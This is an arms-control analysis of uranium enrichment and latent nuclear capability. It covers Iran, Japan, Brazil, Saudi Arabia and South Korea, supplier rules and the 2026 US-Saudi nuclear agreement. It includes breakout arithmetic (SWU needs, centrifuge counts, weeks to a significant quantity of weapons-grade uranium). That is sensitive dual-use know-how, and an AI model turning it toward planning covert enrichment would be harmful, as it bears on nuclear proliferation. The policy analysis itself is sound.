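The early stages take most of the work because enrichment mainly means removing uranium-238. By the time the uranium reaches 4.5 per cent uranium-235, the original 218 kilograms have shrunk to about 21, so the machines have far less material left to sort. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren finds that making 5 per cent fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to make 93 per cent weapons uranium.

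### Reactors need tonnes and bombs need kilograms

A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 4.5 per cent enriched fuel a year, which takes roughly 125,000 SWU to make. Analysts compare this with a weapon by using the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At 90 per cent enrichment, 27.8 kilograms of uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and take about 5,360 SWU to make. One reactor's annual fuel therefore takes as much enrichment work as about 23 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

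By Holdren's figures, a modern Western centrifuge does about 50 SWU a year. A military plant producing one significant quantity a year would need little more than 100 of them, while a civilian plant serving one reactor would need 2,500. If the civilian plant's owner keeps a year's fuel in store, those 20 tonnes could serve as feed for about 34 significant quantities. Starting from that fuel, the whole plant could produce the first in five days, since it would take only about 1,660 more SWU.

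Five days is a theoretical minimum. The operators would first have to reconnect cascades designed for low enrichment, and inspectors at a declared plant would have a good chance of noticing. But a plant's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium does not depend on whether its owner was honest about its purpose. The Netherlands has a very large enrichment industry whose machines could make weapons-grade uranium, but governments trust the Dutch, so few worry about it.

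### How can outsiders judge a fuel claim?

Governments cannot tell a programme's purpose from the machines, so they ask whether it makes sense as a way to supply fuel. They start with the number of reactors, because a country with twenty has an obvious use for an enrichment plant and a country with one usually does not. Enrichment under long-term contracts averaged about $97 per SWU in 2024, so a large reactor's annual enrichment bill would be about $12 million. It is hard to justify building a plant to save that much. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, observes that enrichment or reprocessing rarely makes economic sense for small nuclear energy programmes. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

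Cost is a weaker test of a programme's purpose than it looks, because a state may be willing to pay extra for fuel that nobody can cut off. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks, now that the United States has passed a law banning Russian enriched uranium from 2028. A plant built for this commercial reason would serve equally well to keep a weapons option open.

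The enrichment level is more informative, because uranium enriched above the 5 per cent or so that power reactors use needs a specific user, such as a research reactor or a submarine. Timing also matters. A state may reasonably build a fuel plant a few years before its reactors, but it has less reason to do so if it has no reactors on order or has already bought the fuel elsewhere.

Secrecy is the most damaging sign, though it can have innocent explanations. Companies hide centrifuge designs from competitors, and a government that expects air strikes has reason to bury a plant even if the plant makes only reactor fuel. A state can fail any one of these tests without wanting a bomb, so outsiders have to consider the results together.

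### Iran

Iran has one working power reactor, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and Russia takes the fuel back after use. Holdren estimates that Bushehr needs around 150,000 SWU a year and that Iran's total capacity before the strikes of June 2025 was 60,000 to 100,000. That was too little to fuel Bushehr, but even the lower figure was enough to produce about eleven significant quantities a year.

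The timing also weakens Iran's civilian justification for enrichment. An opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, nine years before the Bushehr reactor first supplied electricity, and Russia had agreed to provide the reactor's fuel. Iran had concealed nuclear work from inspectors, and Goodman notes that the United States concluded the work was intended to produce weapons. The IAEA and Western governments hold that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran insists that its programme has always been peaceful.

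Iran has a serious argument for enriching its own uranium, based on security of supply. In the 1970s it bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution it never received any enriched uranium from the company. Iranian governments have also long planned many more reactors. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted a combination of a weapons option, insurance against a Russian fuel cutoff and a start on making fuel for future reactors. That seems right, and the same centrifuges could have served all three aims.

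Iran first enriched uranium to 20 per cent in 2010, after talks to obtain fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor from abroad broke down. The reactor makes medical isotopes, so this uranium had a civilian use, although the reactor needs very little of it. But enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes 90 per cent of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

The 2015 nuclear deal, which Iran made with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, limited quantities as well as purity. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. Holdren gives the capacity of such machines as 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each, so together they could do about 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year. Iran would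 have needed about 4,400 SWU, or about a year's work, to turn its permitted stock, topped up with natural uranium, into one significant quantity. American officials estimated that Iran could have produced that amount in two to three months before the deal.

The centrifuges permitted under the deal could have supplied only about 3 per cent of Bushehr's needs, so Iran's remaining enrichment programme had almost no value as a fuel supply. Iran could say it had kept its right to enrich, and the other parties could say they would have a year's warning.

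President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In 2021 Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent and then, days after sabotage at Natanz, began enriching to 60 per cent. Iranian officials said the 60 per cent uranium was for medical isotopes, but Iran had no reactor that needed fuel at that level. Holdren estimates that the 440 kilograms it accumulated took about 55,000 SWU. With the same amount of enrichment work, Iran could have made almost nine tonnes of 4.5 per cent fuel, over 40 per cent of a year's supply for a large reactor. This choice is the strongest evidence against Iran's claim that it was enriching for fuel. It doesn't show that Iran had decided to build a bomb, since its leaders may have wanted something to trade for relief from sanctions.

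Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The Associated Press puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, but the IAEA has been unable to verify it since the attacks. Grossi said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Enriching it to weapons grade would take little further work. Holdren calculates that if Iran could recover a quarter of the stock and run about 200 centrifuges, one per cent of the number it had before the attacks, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. Building the bombs would take another month to a year.

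On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the bombing, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

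Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, but it promised to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. Its fear of attack is reasonable, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). But outsiders cannot tell whether Iran is hiding a plant from bombers or from inspectors, so the strikes have made secrecy weaker evidence of its intentions.

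A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that in November Iran's security chief again ruled out sending the country's enriched uranium abroad under any deal with Washington. In an interview that Iranian media carried on 6 December, Araghchi said that Iran remained ready to talk, but that the United States must first meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence. Iran's refusal to give up the stock makes sense if the stock is its main bargaining asset, but little sense as fuel policy, since Bushehr cannot use 60 per cent uranium.

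### Japan

Japan easily passes the reactor test. It imports most of its energy and has more than 30 operable power reactors, although it has restarted only some of them since the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its plutonium is harder to explain. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France, which reprocessed its spent fuel. The nearly nine tonnes in Japan amount to more than 1,000 significant quantities. A weapons designer would not choose plutonium from ordinary power reactors, but Miller notes that it is usable in weapons.

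Japanese planners had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, traces civilian reprocessing to a mistaken fear that the world would run short of cheap uranium. Engineers hoped to build "breeder" reactors that would make more plutonium than they used. Japan's prototype, Monju, rarely ran, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. That left the more expensive option of mixing plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors, and only a handful of Japanese reactors have used this mixed fuel.

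The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is meant to separate up to eight tonnes of plutonium a year, or another 1,000 significant quantities. Construction began in 1993. After more than two dozen delays, the operator announced in 2024 that it would finish the plant by March 2027. In 2018 the government promised to reduce the plutonium stock and to separate only as much as the country's reactors could use. To keep that promise, Japan will have to run Rokkasho far below capacity unless many more reactors take the mixed fuel.

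Japan therefore does poorly on cost and timing, but well on secrecy, because it publishes its plutonium holdings and the IAEA inspects its plants. Sokolski is less reassured, pointing to weapons-usable material that operators in Japan and Britain could not account for. As for motive, an internal Foreign Ministry study in 1969 recommended a policy close to hedging, in which Japan would choose not to have nuclear weapons but keep the economic and technical potential to make them.

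Rokkasho also has a local explanation. The surrounding prefecture, Aomori, agreed to store spent fuel from all over Japan on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the government cancelled the project, Aomori could demand that the fuel be sent back, and reactors elsewhere might have to close for lack of storage space. The cost test cannot distinguish a hedge against reactor closures from a hedge against a military threat. Whatever its original purpose, the plant would give Japan a much larger weapons option than Iran has ever had.

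### Brazil

Brazil also has a real but modest need for fuel. It has two power reactors at Angra, and a state company enriches uranium for them at Resende, using centrifuges that the navy developed. By about 2022 the plant could meet around 70 per cent of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller reactor. Brazil still depends on foreign suppliers for much of its enrichment, and its programme is too small for a national plant to make obvious commercial sense.

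The centrifuges came from a secret programme that Brazil's military government began in the late 1970s. Miller counts Brazil among the states that pursued nuclear weapons and later stopped. Under the civilian governments that followed, the 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspection agency in 1991, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. In 2004, Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors, citing commercial secrecy, but the two sides reached a compromise.

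Brazil's navy also wants fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine, which it does not expect to have before the 2030s. The navy plans to use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. This real but military need gives Brazil a reason to enrich uranium beyond the level its power reactors use. Brazil and the IAEA have been negotiating special arrangements for the period when the fuel is outside normal inspection.

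Iranian officials can fairly point out that Brazil, too, has few reactors, once ran a secret nuclear programme and plans to make naval fuel. But Brazil has not built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors can visit its plants. It also has better relations with Washington, which must account for some of the difference in how governments treat the two countries.

### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

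Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to acquire them. Their data come from Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which lists 253 sensitive facilities and records whether each had foreign help, served a military purpose or may have been secret for a time.

That ten of the 31 states with this ability acquired weapons shows only that many others stopped short of doing so. It does not mean that a civilian enrichment plant has a one-in-three chance of leading to a bomb, since several of the ten built their plants because they already wanted weapons. The Netherlands, one of the 21 that never acquired them, built its plants for commerce.

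The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Matthew Kroenig looked instead at foreign help. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) compared countries over time by how many peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements they had signed. Those with more agreements were more likely to seek or acquire weapons, and he found a link even for agreements about nuclear power. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) concentrated on "sensitive assistance", his term for help with enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. States that received it were more likely to acquire weapons, while he found civilian aid much less important. The two disagree over whether suppliers should worry about training and reactors or mainly about fuel-making plants.

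Miller asked whether states with actual power reactors, not just agreements, were more likely to start a weapons programme. He used about 6,200 observations, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 per cent for a country without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with a reactor had the higher chance, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent.

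Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes weapons easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for such differences. None showed a statistically significant effect of power programmes on the pursuit of weapons, and in seven the estimated effect was negative. In one model with economic controls, a power programme raised the estimated odds of pursuing weapons by 40 per cent, which he could not distinguish from chance, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

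These results depend on very few events. The percentages imply that only 15 weapons programmes began in the sample, and only one of those, Argentina's, in a country with a working power reactor. Historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but argues that a large effect should still have been visible.

The figures for states that succeeded in getting a bomb are even more sensitive to how a single country is classified. Among 17 weapons programmes since 1954, four of the nine in countries with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight in countries without one. Counting North Korea as a country with an energy programme changes the success rates from 44 and 37.5 per cent to 50 and 28.5 per cent.

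Miller suggests that power programmes might restrain a state because they attract intelligence agencies and inspectors, and because they make the state dependent on foreign fuel and equipment that suppliers can withhold. A government determined to get a bomb may therefore do better without reactors. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s depended on getting a reactor from abroad, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

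Miller's study tests power reactors, not enrichment plants, though it is sometimes taken as reassurance about civilian nuclear technology in general. A country that buys its fuel abroad is restrained by both outside attention and the threat of a fuel cutoff. A country that makes its own fuel still attracts attention but has less to fear from a cutoff. Miller's results about reactors and Kroenig's about fuel-making technology can therefore both be right.

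### What does latent capability buy?

A state might also benefit from the ability to build a bomb even if it never builds one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries with this ability were less likely to be the target of military disputes. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), however, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue that the ability brings few of the advantages of a weapon and can lead to sanctions and other pressure. *Atomic Ambiguity* adds another possible benefit: the United States may seek to cooperate with some of these states because their intentions are uncertain.

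Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings. A state that wants concessions must make both a credible threat to build a bomb and a credible promise not to if its demands are met. Its bargaining position is therefore best when it has enough capability to make the threat believable, but not so much that others doubt the promise. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), also makes restraint central, arguing that latent capability can deter enemies but that a state which appears to be racing for a weapon invites attack. On either account, Iran was in a stronger position in 2015, when it could trade limits on its programme for sanctions relief, than in 2025, when it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

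Comparing latent states with others is difficult because governments do not acquire enrichment plants at random. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have a nuclear-armed ally, which may be why few countries threaten them. Attacks can also remove a state from the sample before it counts as latent. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the data may not record either attack as a dispute with a latent state. The wars with Iran, which came after the period that Fuhrmann and Tkach studied, are only one case, but they are strong evidence against the idea that latent capability protects its owner.

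Supplier policy may also have limited how many civilian programmes led to weapons. In the 1970s foreign companies and governments proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case the buyer cited its energy programme. According to Miller, the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sales or securing tighter safeguards. He thinks the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb may have helped prevent that outcome, because it led governments to impose controls. If so, the small number of weapons programmes is not evidence that states would have been as restrained without those controls.

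## How has civilian nuclear demand weakened limits on enrichment?

Supplier governments have kept enrichment and reprocessing plants scarce mainly by refusing to sell them, and every refusal means a lost contract. But they also want to sell reactors, keep allies content and find new sources of fuel, and each of these aims has at some point led them to relax the limits.

### Competition for reactor orders

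In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with plants to enrich uranium, make fuel rods and reprocess spent fuel. The German manufacturer, Kraftwerk Union, was competing with the American companies that dominated the world market, including Westinghouse, which was already building Brazil's first reactor. The US government would not let its companies export enrichment or reprocessing technology. By offering the whole fuel cycle, the Germans could win an order they might have lost on the reactors alone.

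American policy had also given Brazil a good argument for buying its own enrichment plant, because Brazilian officials could say that their supplier was unreliable. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which supplied nearly all the enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional, including those for Brazil's planned reactors.

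In the same period, the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles contracted to build reprocessing plants for Pakistan and South Korea. Pakistan had one small power reactor at the time and South Korea had none in operation, so neither had much spent fuel to reprocess. South Korea cancelled its plant in January 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold reactor financing and hinted that the alliance was at risk. France kept to the Pakistani contract until 1978. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

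Competition between suppliers weakened the limits in the 1970s, but only until they agreed to stop exporting reprocessing plants. France announced in December 1976 that it would approve no more of these exports, and West Germany followed in June 1977, although Washington never persuaded it to cancel the Brazilian sale. Brazil got little for its money. The German enrichment method, which forced gas through curved nozzles, used a great deal of electricity and never worked on a commercial scale. Only one of the eight reactors in the deal has ever produced power.

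### The suppliers' common rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of meetings that seven supplier governments began in London in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. India had made the plutonium for the test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026). France took part in the meetings although it had not joined the NPT. By 1978 the group had 15 members and had published guidelines asking them to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. It now has 48 members and works by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

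The guidelines did not define restraint, and President George W. Bush tried to replace that standard with a fixed rule. In February 2004, soon after the exposure of Khan's smuggling network, which had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, Bush proposed that the group refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state without a "full-scale, functioning" plant. He also proposed that states renouncing such plants have reliable access to fuel. The G8, a forum of large industrial powers, adopted a one-year moratorium on new transfers that June and renewed it for several years.

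The NSG never adopted Bush's rule. Canada, a leading uranium exporter, did not want to give up the option of enriching its own uranium. A closed list also rewards any state that qualifies before it closes, and in 2006 Argentina announced that it would revive its old enrichment plant. The rule would have divided states by when they built their plants, regardless of their conduct since, which is hard to reconcile with the words "without discrimination" in Article IV.

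The United States then turned to criteria that any state could in principle meet, and the group adopted them in 2011. The buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement and have the Additional Protocol in force. A state without the protocol can qualify if it has "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional system approved by the agency's board. This wording suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. The guidelines also encourage suppliers of enrichment plants to keep the design secret from the host country, an arrangement the industry calls a black box.

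The Nuclear Suppliers Group had already made a large exception for a favoured partner in 2008, when, at American urging, it exempted India from its rule that buyers outside the five nuclear-weapon states must put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Bush administration officials had predicted reactor sales. The Arms Control Association (2026), which compares the Saudi agreement with the Indian exemption, reports that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

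### The Emirati promise

In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, which the suppliers' rules did not require. Such American agreements are called "123 agreements" after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them before significant nuclear exports. Officials began to call the Emirati terms the "gold standard", and many in Congress also use the phrase to cover acceptance of the Additional Protocol.

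The Emirates then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The reactors have run on imported fuel, which is good evidence that a new nuclear country does not need an enrichment plant.

Emirati negotiators also secured the right to ask for talks on amending the agreement if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable terms. The clause made the promise easier to accept at home, but it also meant that a US concession to a neighbour could lead the Emirates to seek new terms.

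Few governments followed. Vietnam made only a non-binding statement in its 2014 agreement, and Jordan refused the terms. Only two of the 26 American agreements now in place, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the standard (Menton, Carnegie Endowment, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Russia and China, which dominate the market for new reactors, do not ask buyers for the same promise, so an American negotiator who insists on it may lose the sale without stopping the buyer from building an enrichment plant.

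### How the Saudi agreement came about

In a 2008 memorandum with Washington, Saudi Arabia said it intended to rely on the international fuel market instead of enrichment and reprocessing. But by 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, was planning for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", with fuel for domestic use and export.

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, but it has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for two, of 1.4 gigawatts each. Each would need about 125,000 SWU of enrichment a year, or somewhat more given its size, so the pair would need roughly $24 million worth a year at 2024 contract prices. That is far too little to justify an enrichment plant. The Saudis also want to use their own uranium, but a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency describes the known deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. A plant might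 make commercial sense if it exported most of its output, though established companies would have a long head start.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did, and he repeated the point in 2023. Saudi Arabia has not been found in breach of the NPT, and some of these statements may be meant to make Washington take its security more seriously. They still count against the civilian justification, because they connect the kingdom's nuclear plans to a rival's weapons rather than to Saudi demand for electricity.

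Saudi Arabia's talks with Washington stalled repeatedly over enrichment and the Additional Protocol for more than a decade, under administrations of both parties. On 19 November 2025, the two countries' energy ministers announced that they had finished negotiating (Saudi Gazette, 2025). The American minister, Chris Wright, told Fox News that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, but the Arms Control Association found it unclear whether he meant that day's declaration or the agreement to come. The same month, the administration told Congress that it would not require the Additional Protocol.

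Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026 and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on 22 July, the day President Trump announced it. The next day Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. He also wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". But the text sent to Congress on 24 August contains no condition about Israel and sets out a route to enrichment.

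### What the agreement allows

Under the 30-year agreement, Saudi Arabia and the United States will carry out a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The study will cover commercial prospects, American interests and the risk of proliferation. The agreement does not give Saudi Arabia consent to enrich or commit the United States to supply a plant. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments agree in writing after the study, and at first only to 5 per cent. After a second study they could raise the limit to 20 per cent, for the fuel that some newer reactor designs need.

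The difference between the two limits matters if anyone diverts uranium to a hidden plant. To produce one significant quantity at 90 per cent, operators would need about 530 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent and 1,540 SWU, or about 127 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent and 510 SWU. With 100 modern centrifuges of 50 SWU a year each, this would take about 16 weeks from 5 per cent and a little over five weeks from 20 per cent.

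The agreement bars the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a black-box plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil, but the published text contains no terms for one. Any such terms may be in two classified side letters. Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, cites a Wall Street Journal report that an unfavourable study would keep the Saudis from enriching for only ten years, after which they could enrich alone or with another country's help (Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

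A separate safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit sites involved in the cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. They would have no general right to visit places Saudi Arabia had not declared. They also could not inspect centrifuge research that used no nuclear material, or uranium mines and mills the Saudis ran on their own. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before cooperation can begin.

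### The arguments for and against it

The administration makes a mainly commercial case. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy promises exports, jobs and a partnership worth billions of dollars. Westinghouse would be the main beneficiary if the Saudis chose its AP1000 reactor, in a deal Al-Monitor (2026) valued at tens of billions.

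Other supporters care more about influence. *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, contains differing opinions, but several contributors thought the realistic alternative was a Saudi programme with a different supplier rather than no programme. A reactor ties its owner to the seller for decades through fuel, training and safety rules. Saudi Arabia also appears to have agreed to work only with suppliers that the United States accepts, which would make it harder for the Saudis to obtain sensitive technology from China, Russia or Pakistan.

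Richard Nephew, a former American official, criticised the deal when only press reports were available but viewed it more favourably after reading the text. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) argues that the United States keeps a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. He also values the decision to include conversion in the study, because a country that cannot produce large amounts of uranium gas cannot easily feed a secret enrichment plant. He still worries about the precedent and about what would happen if the Saudis cheated.

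Critics focus on the missing inspections and on that precedent. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject...* (2026) points out that Washington has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Doing so here without the Additional Protocol would depart from criteria that Washington persuaded the NSG to adopt. The association also doubts that the United States could keep a plant from being nationalised or its secrets from leaking. It expects Iran to refuse both a long enrichment moratorium and the Additional Protocol if its neighbour has to accept neither.

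Sokolski and Squassoni, who deny that the NPT includes a right to make fuel, urged the incoming Congress in November to put conditions on the agreement. Sokolski proposes that parties stop helping additional states to enrich, which would rule out a Saudi plant. In FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the analyst Andrea Stricker asks Congress to demand a new text that bans conversion, enrichment and reprocessing and requires the protocol.

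Stricker's answer to the argument about lost business is the strongest: there is no public evidence that China or Russia offered Riyadh enrichment or conversion. Russia has a commercial reason not to, since its state company, Rosatom, likes to sell reactors with fuel for their whole working lives. American companies could likewise lose fuel contracts to an American-built enrichment plant. The risk of losing orders is therefore a reason to relax conditions on reactors, but a weak reason to offer enrichment.

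The supporters' best argument is the American veto, but its value depends on documents the public cannot see. If a side letter does free Saudi Arabia to enrich after ten years, the veto would do little more than delay enrichment. Even without such a letter, American consent covers only material and equipment under the agreement, and a Saudi plant built with other technology would fall outside it. The inspection gap is more serious, because the Additional Protocol is meant to help inspectors find undeclared plants. Washington could have offered the same study and reactors and still insisted on the protocol, although the Saudis had refused it for years and might have gone elsewhere.

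### Its passage through Congress

The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. House Democrats announced a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October.

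On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" and said Saudi Arabia did not need nuclear electricity because it had gas, oil, wind and sun. Reuters thought the resolution unlikely to pass both houses (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Two days later, the Arab Gulf States Institute expected the agreement to take effect before the end of the month, but thought the Democratic majorities taking office in January could make it hard to carry out (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords. Because the study alone takes two years, a decision on enrichment will probably fall to Trump's successor.

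### South Korea and the exceptions for allies

American presidents have long made exceptions for allies. In 1977 Jimmy Carter, who opposed reprocessing at home and abroad, let Japan start its first reprocessing plant after its government objected strongly. A later agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. South Koreans have asked ever since why their country should have fewer reprocessing rights than Japan.

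South Korea has a much stronger civilian case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia. It has more than 20 reactors that use enriched uranium and together need at least 2.5 million SWU a year, worth about $240 million at 2024 prices. That is enough demand to keep a commercial enrichment plant running. South Korea's spent-fuel pools are also filling up, which gives it a reason to want reprocessing, although reprocessing would leave it with highly radioactive waste and separated plutonium to manage.

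South Korea's record and security situation give other governments reasons to be cautious about letting it enrich uranium. It had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, and in 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium without declaring it. Both Koreas promised in a 1992 declaration not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but North Korea has broken that promise. In opinion polls, most South Koreans regularly say they want their country to have nuclear weapons.

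The current US–South Korean agreement, from 2015, allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission approves. The United States opposed using that option until November 2025, when Trump agreed after a summit with President Lee Jae Myung to support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. He also backed Lee's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which gives South Korea a military use for enriched uranium.

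| Partner and date of agreement | Enrichment | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Renounced | In force |
| South Korea, 2015 | Below 20%, if a joint commission approves | In force |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Up to 5% after a study and written consent; up to 20% after a second study | Not required |

Formal talks on carrying out the summit's agreements began in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). The Korean columnist 유 (2026) wrote in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* that by mid-July the working-level negotiations on enrichment and reprocessing were struggling and moving far more slowly than expected. In September the two governments were still negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, which would not use American technology.

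The Saudi agreement gave Seoul a new argument. Four days after Trump announced it, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) contrasted American willingness to let Saudi Arabia enrich with the limits on South Korea. The comparison is fair because South Korea has a large nuclear industry and accepts the Additional Protocol, while Saudi Arabia has neither a power reactor nor the protocol. A supplier that grants Saudi Arabia's weaker claim will find it hard to explain why it refuses South Korea's.

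### New customers for enriched uranium

For most of the past fifteen years, governments had a weak commercial case for building enrichment plants. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan and Germany shut reactors, and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. Spot prices for enrichment fell by roughly three-quarters between 2010 and 2018. They have more than recovered since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Western utilities want to replace Russian supplies. An American official said in Seoul in October that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity for reactors at home and abroad (Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

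Most of the planned expansion is in countries that already enrich, such as the United States, France and the Netherlands, so it gives no new country the option to build weapons. But the shortage lets governments without enrichment plants present one as a useful addition to world supply. The Saudi agreement refers to the "long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries, which would have been hard to take seriously when prices were at their lowest.

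Some advanced reactors also need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which until recently only Russia sold commercially. If these reactors become common, a state will be able to give an ordinary commercial reason for enriching above 5 per cent, and outsiders will lose one of their more useful warning signs.

### How much have the limits eroded?

More than half a century after the NPT came into force, few countries enrich uranium. About fourteen have working plants or had them until recently: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, until the 2025 bombing. Some of these plants are very small. South Africa also used to enrich uranium.

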